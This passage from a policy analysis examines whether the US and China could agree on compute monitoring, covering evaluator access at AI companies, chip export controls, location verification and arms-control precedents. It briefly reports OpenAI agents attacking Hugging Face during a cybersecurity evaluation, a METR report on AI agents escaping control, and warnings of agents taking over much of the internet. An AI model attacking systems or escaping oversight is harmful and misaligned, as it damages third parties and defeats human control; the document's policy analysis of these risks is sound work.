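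Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their models in China. In testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) said that Anthropic also refuses to serve companies anywhere that are majority-owned by entities based in China. A company that refuses to sell to Chinese-owned businesses is unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors where it trains its next model. Inspectors could learn things that distillation cannot reveal, such as how the company organises training and which models are in development.

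Chinese companies would also have secrets to protect, including much of their training data and the size of their chip stocks. Many of them publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run, so theft of those weights would do them little harm. If the American accusations are right, an inspector who examined a training run might also find answers from American models in the data. The company could then face sanctions or lawsuits over something unrelated to the treaty.

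Open-weight Chinese models could also increase what a cap costs American developers. ABC News reports that the cheaper Chinese models have gained customers among American companies, even though US controls deny China the most advanced chips. American developers can charge more mainly because their models are better. If Chinese models are about seven months behind, as an estimate Finke cites suggests, a cap that stopped American developers from improving their models for a year or two could let Chinese developers catch up. American developers would then be charging for models little better than those customers could download for free.

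A cap would probably cost American AI companies more revenue than Chinese ones, which already compete on price. American companies would keep some advantages, including reliable service and software built around their models.

### What companies have let outsiders see

The best recent evidence of what AI companies will disclose is the access that Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators in late 2026. Both acted after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to give evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, then made a similar promise.

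Anthropic went further, admitting six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and giving them company equipment, desks and roughly the access that its own risk assessment teams have. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls within them. In a Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026) quotes the company's examples, which include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

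METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had gone more smoothly, and METR noted no important redactions beyond those it explained in the text. That report examined whether AI agents inside the companies might escape control. The later one examined how fast a company was improving its models, which is closer to what competitors, or a government under a cap, would want to know. Two reports are limited evidence, but they suggest that companies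 become more secretive as the questions get closer to their progress.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six of its staff working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited their work. In a published report, they may use what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

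*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot that gives Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of intellectual property. Transluce cannot publish results about internal models, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Transluce calls the access "not comparable" to an employee's.

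Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Von Arx said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

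One part of the programme comes close to compute monitoring. OpenAI plans to let METR sample saved versions of a model, and records of its behaviour, from the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks). This shows that a developer can open a very valuable training run to outsiders when it chooses them, sets the scope of their access and controls what information leaves the company.

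A company would lose most of those protections under a foreign inspector. It would not choose the inspector, who would report to a rival government or to an international body in which that government had a say. The company could not be allowed to redact evidence of a violation. Washington or Beijing would also be unlikely to accept a favourable conclusion if the company had withheld the evidence for it. The public has to accept the conclusion of METR's report on that basis.

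Compute inspectors might need less access to a company than METR does. METR wants to know whether a model is deceptive or dangerous, which requires broad access to the model and the people who train it. Inspectors might need to know only whether a group of chips had trained a model at all. Amodo says a company could prove this without revealing its weights, training data or customer data. The firm builds tools for such proofs and has an interest in their success.

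Companies have also begun to publish some totals. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute between uses. Anthropic chose the measure and the date itself, so a rival government could not rely on the figures. But their publication suggests that companies could tolerate having to declare a few agreed totals, though they would probably find it much harder to accept having to hand over the underlying records.

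### What the companies ask for

Many people in the industry now favour some form of international coordination. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, which said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They signed as individuals, and asking for tools commits their employers to very little. Some wanted more. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown.

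Amodei's September essay proposes embedded evaluators, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as compliance can be verified. It argues that coordinated pacing could give developers time for safety work while letting them keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out principles for American legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself.

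Anthropic also wants to keep China behind in AI. In an essay about the two countries in 2028, it argues that democracies must lead in AI and should protect their advantage in compute. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Amodei's latest proposals include support for three bills to tighten chip controls. A company can consistently want both a safety agreement and a lead, but Beijing would be accepting monitoring from a country whose companies are lobbying to limit China's hardware.

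After the September essay, China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Chinese officials may therefore see an agreement as a commercial plan if an American company supports it.

The industry also has campaign groups that spend money on elections. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that these groups did poorly in that month's US midterms while groups favouring AI safety did well. Candidates mostly argued about domestic matters such as jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, so the results are weak evidence of how hard either side would fight over a treaty.

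### Would a shared limit suit companies that are afraid to slow down alone?

A developer that slows down alone can lose its customers, but if its rivals slow down too, it may lose nothing and save the cost of training. By this argument, a treaty would free companies from a race that none of them can leave alone. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's essay, and Altman had already said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to pause its training temporarily, which suggests that a company can bear a short stop when its leaders are frightened enough.

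Whether a longer stop would be profitable depends on where a new model's revenue comes from. In a simple example, two equal developers each earn 100 from their current models, and training the next one costs 30. The new model brings in some revenue from customers neither company had before, and a company that trains alone also takes 40 in revenue from its rival.

| What a company earns after training costs | If the new revenue is 10 | If the new revenue is 50 |
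|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 100 | 100 |
| Both train | 80 | 120 |
| It trains and its rival holds back | 120 | 160 |
| It holds back and its rival trains | 60 | 60 |

Whether a limit that bound both companies would leave them better off depends on whether new revenue is below 30, the cost of training. With new revenue of 10, each company would train regardless of what the other did, yet both would be better off under the limit. With new revenue of 50, both would do better by racing, and each would have a commercial reason to oppose the limit.

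Fixed commitments lower that threshold. If contracts already oblige each company to pay 20 of the 30, holding back saves only 10, so a shared limit leaves the companies better off only when the new revenue is less than 10. Anthropic's twelvefold growth in a year suggests that the new revenue is large, though some of that growth came from rivals and some from selling existing models to more people.

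These numbers don't include disasters. A company that expects its next model to cause one has another reason to want a limit. Amodei, for example, warns of AI agents taking over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that the company calling for restraint was winning the race. A company can both fear a disaster and want to protect its lead. Limiting the rate of progress would keep today's leader in front, while a fixed cap would let everyone else catch up, so the leader can sincerely want a rate limit and still lobby against a cap.

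Developers would also need their governments to act. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. A treaty and the laws implementing it could solve that problem. The treaty would also have to bind Chinese developers, or American developers would be holding back while cheap competing models improved.

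Cloud companies, equipment makers and lenders would gain much less from a shared limit. A developer that trains less saves money, but its suppliers have already borrowed against some of the income they would lose. Governments could reduce these losses by announcing a cap several years in advance, so that companies could let contracts expire and sign smaller ones. However, chip stocks would grow during the delay, which would make a later breakout faster.

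## How do American chip export controls affect the bargain?

US policy partly determines how fast China's stock of chips grows. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. These export controls also cover many chips made in foreign factories, because those factories use American technology. The controls work only while other governments cooperate, especially those of Taiwan and the Netherlands.

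China has some leverage too. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, and in 2025 it held back supplies until Washington eased some restrictions. But it has no similar control over how many AI chips American companies can buy. A treaty might therefore require the United States to trade away an advantage that China couldn't match.

Beijing could see monitoring as a way to make its disadvantage permanent. According to Epoch AI, the United States has about seven times as much recently installed AI compute as China. If an agreement stopped both countries from adding chips, that ratio would last as long as the agreement did. If the agreement limited only training runs and left the export controls in place, China would be opening its data centres to the United States while the United States was still trying to limit their growth.

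The controls also make it risky for China to declare its chips honestly. A full list would include smuggled chips, and their serial numbers could lead American prosecutors to the dealers. Negotiators could offer an amnesty for chips declared on the first day, but many in Congress would probably call that a reward for smuggling.

### The controls in December 2026

American companies may still sell China some older chips. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Washington allows sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sees no need for further limits on the older chips.

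Chinese companies have also rented chips that they could not buy, often in Southeast Asia. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. It requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that the site will provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries (see the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

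"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That is enough for a training run of 10^24 operations in five or six weeks, but far too few for one of 10^26.

Data centres that work together as one system count as one site. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American-owned. The department is taking comments until 19 January, so the details could change.

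To comply, an operator has to know how much compute its customers use and who ultimately owns those customers. This is in effect one-sided compute monitoring of Chinese developers abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes a narrower purpose of stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on shipments.

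Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory that develops the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. This worst-case forecast comes from unnamed sources, and Washington could still grant licences. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months. Finke cites an existing lag of about seven months, so even a nine-month lag would be a modest increase.

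Congress is about to tighten the controls further through the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the final House version contains three export-control acts and that Congress was on track to pass them within days of 9 December. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. CFi.CN's *美国防法案拟禁英伟达Blackwell芯片出口18个月* (2026) reports that another, the MATCH Act, would press American allies to restrict chip-making equipment. It also reports that the bill would require licences for remote access and give Congress more power to review chip exports.

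If the bill became law in December, the Blackwell ban would run until at least June 2028. A president who wanted to offer those chips in a treaty before then would probably have to persuade Congress to change the law.

### The H20 and the alleged backdoors

The third act in the bill, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to verify where exported chips are. An earlier version of this idea contributed to a 2025 dispute over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to sell in China within American export limits. The H20 had about 15% of the H100's peak speed but more memory, which made it better at running models than at training them. The US government stopped those sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then told Nvidia in mid-July that it would grant licences.

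In May, US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which called for chips that could report their location. The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July recommended exploring location checks for advanced chips. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in its H20 chip. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking, said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature, and asked the company for an explanation and documents.

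Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that allowed remote access or control, and the regulator had published no technical evidence of any. On 5 August Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, rejected building "kill switches" into chips, arguing that hackers would exploit them. A week later, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Those trackers were separate from the chips, so Chinese buyers could have reason to worry even if Nvidia's denial was true.

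On 11 August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. The next day, news outlets reported that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. Later that month Nvidia told component makers to stop work on it. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies not to buy another Nvidia chip made for China, and by November Beijing had reportedly barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres. When Trump agreed in December to allow sales of the stronger H200, Beijing again decided which Chinese companies could buy it.

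Beijing may not have acted mainly out of fear of surveillance. It also wanted companies to buy Huawei's chips. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had said on television that China was getting only America's fourth-best chip and that Washington wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. His remarks reportedly offended senior Chinese officials. The later restriction on state-funded data centres applied to all foreign AI chips, whether or not anyone suspected they could be tracked.

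The episode is therefore weak evidence that Beijing would refuse monitoring it had helped design and that also applied to the United States. It is better evidence that a rival can easily reject a reporting function inside an American chip, since a mere proposal in Congress for such a function was enough for a regulator to question the chip's safety.

### Where location checks stand now

The Chip Security Act has changed since 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be software, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first, and wants random or short-notice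 visits instead.

Another option is to check a chip's location by having a server send it a question that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. The test fails if someone copies the chip's secret key and answers from elsewhere, and it does not show what the chip is computing.

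Nvidia's trade association called the chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who backs the act, says Nvidia staff told him the mandates were feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But Foster's account is plausible, because in December 2025 Nvidia had announced a tool that helps customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in.

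The March text covers exports to any foreign country, so it would also apply to H200s that Nvidia sells legally to China. American law could then require those chips to report their location, as Beijing already suspects American chips do. The Commerce Department could choose site audits instead of signals, but then inspectors acting under American rules would need access to Chinese data centres.

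### Monitoring without trusting the rival's chips

The distrust is mutual. Washington bars Huawei equipment from American networks partly because it fears Chinese spying. Neither government could resolve its suspicions by examining the other's chips under a microscope. In 2013 the engineer Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing the electrical properties of a few transistors, without adding parts or altering the visible layout.

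The cable taps that turn a site's traffic into fingerprints avoid this problem because they sit outside the AI chips. An optical splitter, which has no software or electronics, copies the light in a cable. One copy goes to a device that the owner's country made and the other to a device that the verifying country made. A fingerprint leaves the building only if both devices produce the same one. The verifier knows the fingerprint is genuine because its own device calculated it, and the owner knows the verifier's device has not added other data to the message.

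Both sides still have to trust the splitters and the one-way links that carry the verifier's questions into the building. These parts are simple enough for either government to examine by picking one at random, replacing it with a spare and taking it apart in a laboratory. A regulator could still allege a backdoor, but its own engineers would have had a chance to look for one.

Several other things would still require trust:

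- Each government has to trust its own processors, including the suppliers behind them.
- Both have to trust the cameras, seals and guards that would reveal an extra cable or a swapped device.
- The sealed machine that repeats samples of the work is much more complex than a splitter and therefore harder to secure.
- A device could fail on purpose to send a signal, with each failure carrying one bit of information. The parties would need to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

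Either government could also practise attacks on copies of the equipment before trying one at a real site. The devices cannot monitor undeclared data centres.

This approach answers part of a broader Chinese objection. Chatham House, a British policy institute, says China cannot accept verification that gives a third party access to confidential model weights and training processes. A cable tap gives the verifier access to neither, but the sealed machine would still need the weights, and China would have to trust that the weights stayed inside.

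### Do the controls push Beijing towards a deal?

Supporters of the controls can argue that a shortage of chips gives Beijing a reason to negotiate. The controls may also make monitoring easier, because a few companies outside China make most of the world's AI chips and keep sales records.

The United States has used export controls to get inspections in China before, on a modest scale. Under a 2004 understanding, American officials visit Chinese companies to check how they use controlled American goods, and China's commerce ministry arranges the visits. In October 2022, Washington announced that it could blacklist companies whose governments kept blocking these checks. The ministry then allowed more visits, and by December Washington had cleared about 25 Chinese companies. The pressure worked because Beijing knew what it had to do to relieve it. The visits covered particular American goods,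 though, and did not show anyone what a leading AI laboratory was doing.

Chinese AI companies are now under much greater pressure. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes it as coming from both the US government and their American competitors. But no one has told Beijing which inspections it would have to accept to regain access to American chips. Until Washington makes such an offer, Chinese companies can respond only by finding other chips.

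Many of the chips would come from Huawei, and outsiders disagree widely about how many it makes. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000, including chips built from a large stock of parts that TSMC had made, apparently without knowing that Huawei was the real customer. The estimates differ by about 600,000 chips. Even if each chip had only half the computing power of an H100, together they would have more than twenty times the computing power of the 13,000 H100s that could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about seven months.

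Huawei still produces far less AI computing power than Nvidia. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's output would be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster. Shortages of high-bandwidth memory, which Washington also restricts, limit how many chips Huawei can finish. These estimates are a year old, but they suggest that the controls have preserved a large American lead while encouraging an industry whose chips Washington cannot count well.

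It is less clear whether Chinese chips would be harder to count under a treaty. They are harder to count than legal Nvidia exports if Beijing doesn't help, because the sales records are in China. But they come from a few large factories, where inspectors could record each batch if Beijing cooperated, and that should make them easier to count than smuggled chips. Because the controls encourage both smuggling and domestic production, they make chips harder to count before an agreement and make any later count depend on Chinese cooperation.

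The controls also affect how Beijing interprets American talk about safety. When Congress moved in July 2026 to add the three acts to the defence bill, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over AI hardware makes safety talks vulnerable to suspicion about intent and relative advantage. It also says that Bessent, who leads the trade negotiations that produced those talks, is likely to play an important part in them. His department helped write the November rule on rented chips. Having one official deal with both subjects could make a trade easier to arrange, but it could also persuade Beijing that the safety talks and the chip restrictions are part of the same plan.

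The argument that export controls pressure China into a deal is currently the weaker of the two. Chip shortages can lead to a deal only if Washington is willing to end them, and the defence bill would make that harder. The claim that controls have already pushed China into self-sufficiency is also overstated, because Chinese laboratories still want American chips enough to rent them abroad.

### Chips in return for monitoring

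The obvious trade would be to give China more chips, or easier access to them, if it accepted compute monitoring. The United States has already bargained with its export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the return of H20 sales in July 2025 to a deal on rare-earth magnets. That November, the United States suspended a rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies for a year, while China suspended new mineral controls. Each side could soon see whether the other had kept its part of these deals. A monitoring deal would take longer to judge, because monitoring would take months to install and its value would depend on what it found over several years.

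Washington would mainly fear that China might accept inspectors, collect the chips and then expel the inspectors, since the United States could not take the chips back. Even if China complied, more chips would narrow its gap with the United States. In Gan's model, a narrower gap shortens the response window and can make an agreement unworkable. China's armed forces could also use the chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, rules out the trade altogether. He says in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's best AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy."

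Beijing would have the opposite fear, because Washington could stop the next shipment at any time, while China could not recover secrets that inspectors had learned. The United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and then allowed them again within about four months. Buying more from Nvidia would also take customers away from Huawei, so China's own chip industry might be weaker if the American supply stopped.

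Delivering the chips in instalments would reduce the risk for both sides. Suppose Washington agreed to supply 100,000 chips a quarter for three years, or 1.2 million in all. If China expelled the inspectors after the first year, it would keep 400,000 chips and lose 800,000. If it expelled them after eleven quarters, it would keep 1.1 million and lose only 100,000. China's incentive to keep the inspectors would therefore weaken as it received more chips. Washington could avoid this by continuing the supply for as long as the monitoring lasted, but then China would stay dependent on American chips.

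Renting would keep the chips under the supplier's control. A Chinese developer could use American chips in Malaysia, for example, as long as the operator verified its training runs, and the operator could cut off the developer if it broke the rules. The November rule provides a possible legal route, because Washington could attach such conditions to the licences it now requires. However, the developer would have to keep its model in a foreign data centre and could lose access in any dispute between the two governments. The arrangement would also give Washington no information about data centres inside China.

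None of these versions gives Beijing a way to check American data centres. If China alone accepted monitoring, it would give up information about its AI industry in exchange for chips and still have no assurance about American training runs. If both countries accepted it, American companies would have to open their own sites to monitoring while their Chinese rivals got better hardware. The best chips Washington could readily offer before mid-2028 might be H200s, which Beijing has already been reluctant to let Chinese companies buy freely.

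## Why have rivals accepted inspectors in some treaties and refused them in others?

Rival states have signed arms control agreements for three centuries, but only some of those agreements let inspectors in. *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 study by the political scientist Vaynman, counts about 225 agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. Some include extensive monitoring, while others rely on each country to report on itself.

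Five negotiations help explain the difference. The table compares what a monitor had to see, what else inspectors could have learned, what the parties stood to gain, and what changed before they signed.

| | Had to be seen | Inspectors could also have learned | Possible gain | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear test ban, 1963** | Whether a tremor was an earthquake or a test | How weak Soviet forces were | Less fallout, fewer new nuclear powers | Negotiators left out underground tests |
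| **SALT I, 1972** | Missile silos and submarines | Very little, since nobody visited | A ceiling on a costly build-up | Satellites could tell missiles from space rockets |
| **INF Treaty, 1987** | Small mobile missiles and their factories | Secrets of other weapons | Removal of missiles that threatened Europe and the Soviet Union | Moscow accepted inspectors and Washington asked for fewer visits |
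| **Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993** | Whether chemical plants made weapons | Trade secrets | Destruction of stockpiles, secure trade | Industry helped to design the inspections |
| **Biological weapons protocol, 2001 (failed)** | Whether laboratories made weapons | Trade secrets and defence research | Some warning of secret programmes | Too little |

### Three inspections or seven

From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the main difficulty, because their tremors can look like earthquakes. Experts from both sides proposed a network of 170 control posts that they expected to detect 90% of underground tests of five kilotons or more. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the experts left it unclear who would staff the posts and how anyone would decide that a tremor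 justified inspecting the site.

In the nuclear test ban talks of the early 1960s, Washington usually asked for 20 inspections a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. Moscow offered three, then withdrew the offer in November 1961. According to a chronology in Time, Moscow complained that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". In December 1962 Khrushchev again offered two or three, apparently believing that an American negotiator had mentioned a figure between two and four. Kennedy replied that the figure had been eight to ten. Washington came down to seven in February 1963, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six.

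The American request implies about 100 unidentified tremors a year. If the Soviet Union had hidden five tests among them and inspectors had picked sites at random, three visits would have had a 14% chance of reaching at least one test site, seven a 31% chance, and twenty a 68% chance. The risk of detection rose gradually with each added visit, so there was no number at which cheating suddenly became too risky. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but they might also have reached the right place and found no proof.

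Kennedy, in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying by inspectors on their way to a site. This did not address Khrushchev's larger worry that inspectors, as he later wrote, "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." The American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, had guessed this in July 1962, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Moscow also had some reason to suspect American motives, since President Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to open Soviet society to "qualified observers".

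China may have a similar reason to hide how few AI chips it has. Limiting inspectors to the agreed buildings would not help if the secret is the number of chips inside them.

The three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where they could detect them without visiting one another. The ban reduced fallout, but testing continued underground and became routine. An AI treaty that covered only the data centres satellites can see would also avoid the need for inspectors, but it would leave hidden data centres unrestricted.

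### Who decides how much proof is enough?

The dispute over numbers supports Nancy Gallagher's point that "adequate" verification is a political judgement that a treaty's opponents can always challenge. Daley gives the example of cavity decoupling, in which a country muffles a nuclear test by setting it off in a very large underground cave. The method was real, but it depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the digging and the other traces a cheater would leave. Opponents of a test ban assumed that cheating this way would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught.

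Supporters disagreed among themselves too. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that officials in the Kennedy administration differed over how many inspections they needed. Under Eisenhower, Secretary of State Christian Herter would accept an "imperfect" system that discouraged cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one. New American data, which later turned out to be wrong, prolonged the dispute because it seemed to show that the experts had underestimated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes.

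Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, suggested a more useful standard. He compared the risk of a test ban with the risk of having none, and thought having none was riskier. By that standard, a 31% chance of reaching a hidden test might be enough. In Gan's model of an AI pause, a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time is enough to deter it. But an opponent who wants certainty would reject any number of inspections.

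The accepted standard for verification can also change after governments have signed. In the 1970s American officials called verification adequate if they could detect cheating in time to respond before it mattered militarily. The Reagan administration promised "effective" verification instead, which sounded stricter, even though satellites had improved. A future administration could likewise raise the standard for an AI treaty by deciding that monitors must find training runs ten times smaller than before.

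### Counting what satellites could see

The first limits on long-range nuclear missiles needed no foreign inspectors. In SALT I, the 1972 agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide the relevant weapons from them. Egel and Vaynman note that such agreements also set up a joint commission to discuss possible violations.

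An earlier attempt had failed because Moscow refused inspections. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and asked to inspect both missile bases and civilian space centres, because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for missiles and space launches. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites.

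Coe and Vaynman give better satellites much of the credit for the later agreements. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that the change in the rockets mattered separately. It cites a 1971 American intelligence estimate in which analysts told the two programmes apart by their different boosters and launch facilities. Both changes were probably necessary, since analysts need satellite images of a site and have to recognise what it is for.

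Negotiators also chose to limit launchers instead of missiles and warheads, because satellites could count only the launchers. This left a large gap, as both countries then put more warheads on each missile. A limit on large data centres would have a similar gap if developers kept getting more out of each chip.

### When Moscow said yes

The INF Treaty banned missiles that were small and mobile enough to hide in a shed, so satellites alone could not verify the ban. Soviet leaders had long resisted inspections for fear of exposing military weakness. Egel and Vaynman add that the leaders also feared openness to the West would make Soviet citizens doubt their own system.

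That changed quickly after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. In September 1986, at a conference in Stockholm, the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign inspectors check military exercises on its territory. Fifteen months later it signed the INF Treaty, under which American inspectors visited Soviet missile bases and kept a permanent post at the gate of a missile factory in Votkinsk. Soviet inspectors had the same rights in the United States, including a post outside a factory in Utah.

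Washington had asked for even more in March 1987, when it proposed short-notice inspections of any suspicious site, including sites that neither government had declared. Once Moscow showed that it would accept inspections on this scale, American officials had to consider the prospect of Soviet inspectors entering factories that made other secret weapons. Intelligence agencies, defence companies and European allies also objected. In August Washington dropped the demand and settled for visits to sites on an agreed list.

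The argument inside the American government continued. On 10 September, senior advisers went to President Reagan's hotel in Miami to discuss the unresolved issues, and Vaynman reports that the level of verification was first on the list. The following February, while planning another treaty, Secretary of State George Shultz said the administration would have to balance the intrusiveness of inspections against their effect on American security.

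Washington could ask for less inspection partly because Moscow had agreed in July to eliminate these missiles worldwide. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty, and any found afterward would have been a violation, so inspectors did not have to keep an exact count. Compute monitoring would lack this advantage because the United States and China would keep using their AI chips for permitted work.

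The final rules limited how much each side could learn. They allowed 20 short-notice visits a year at first, then 15, then 10, for a maximum of 185 over the 13 years before inspections ended. Vaynman and Volpe explain this phase-out as a way to stop inspectors from observing military units indefinitely.

The Votkinsk factory continued to make a permitted missile with a stage that closely resembled part of a banned one. American inspectors checked large containers as they left, without entering the production halls. The proposed cable taps for AI data centres would similarly let inspectors check what leaves a site without going inside. But an army can't use a missile until it leaves the factory, whereas a laboratory can use a new model inside the data centre where it was trained.

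A government that expects its rival to refuse inspections has little reason to work out what it would have to give up if the rival agreed. The United States and China could each avoid this mistake by running a full trial inspection of one of its own data centres before asking for access to the other's.

### Why chemical plants opened and biological laboratories did not

Many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make some inks and mustard gas. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, therefore needed access to private industry as well as military stockpiles.

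Washington also retreated from its own proposals for chemical weapons inspections. In 1984 it presented a draft treaty that allowed inspections of suspicious government sites at any time. Moscow complained that this favoured the United States, since nearly all Soviet factories belonged to the state. But in August 1987 Moscow accepted compulsory inspections on demand, and by 1991 Washington was asking for a weaker version.

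American chemical companies had joined the discussions years before the treaty was ready. Some opened their plants for practice inspections, which showed negotiators which records they needed and which secrets the companies wanted to protect. In an appendix to their study, Vaynman and Volpe describe how industry pressed for limits on the inspections to protect its trade secrets. It obtained several:

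- Inspectors look hardest at the chemicals closest to weapons and much less at common industrial ones.
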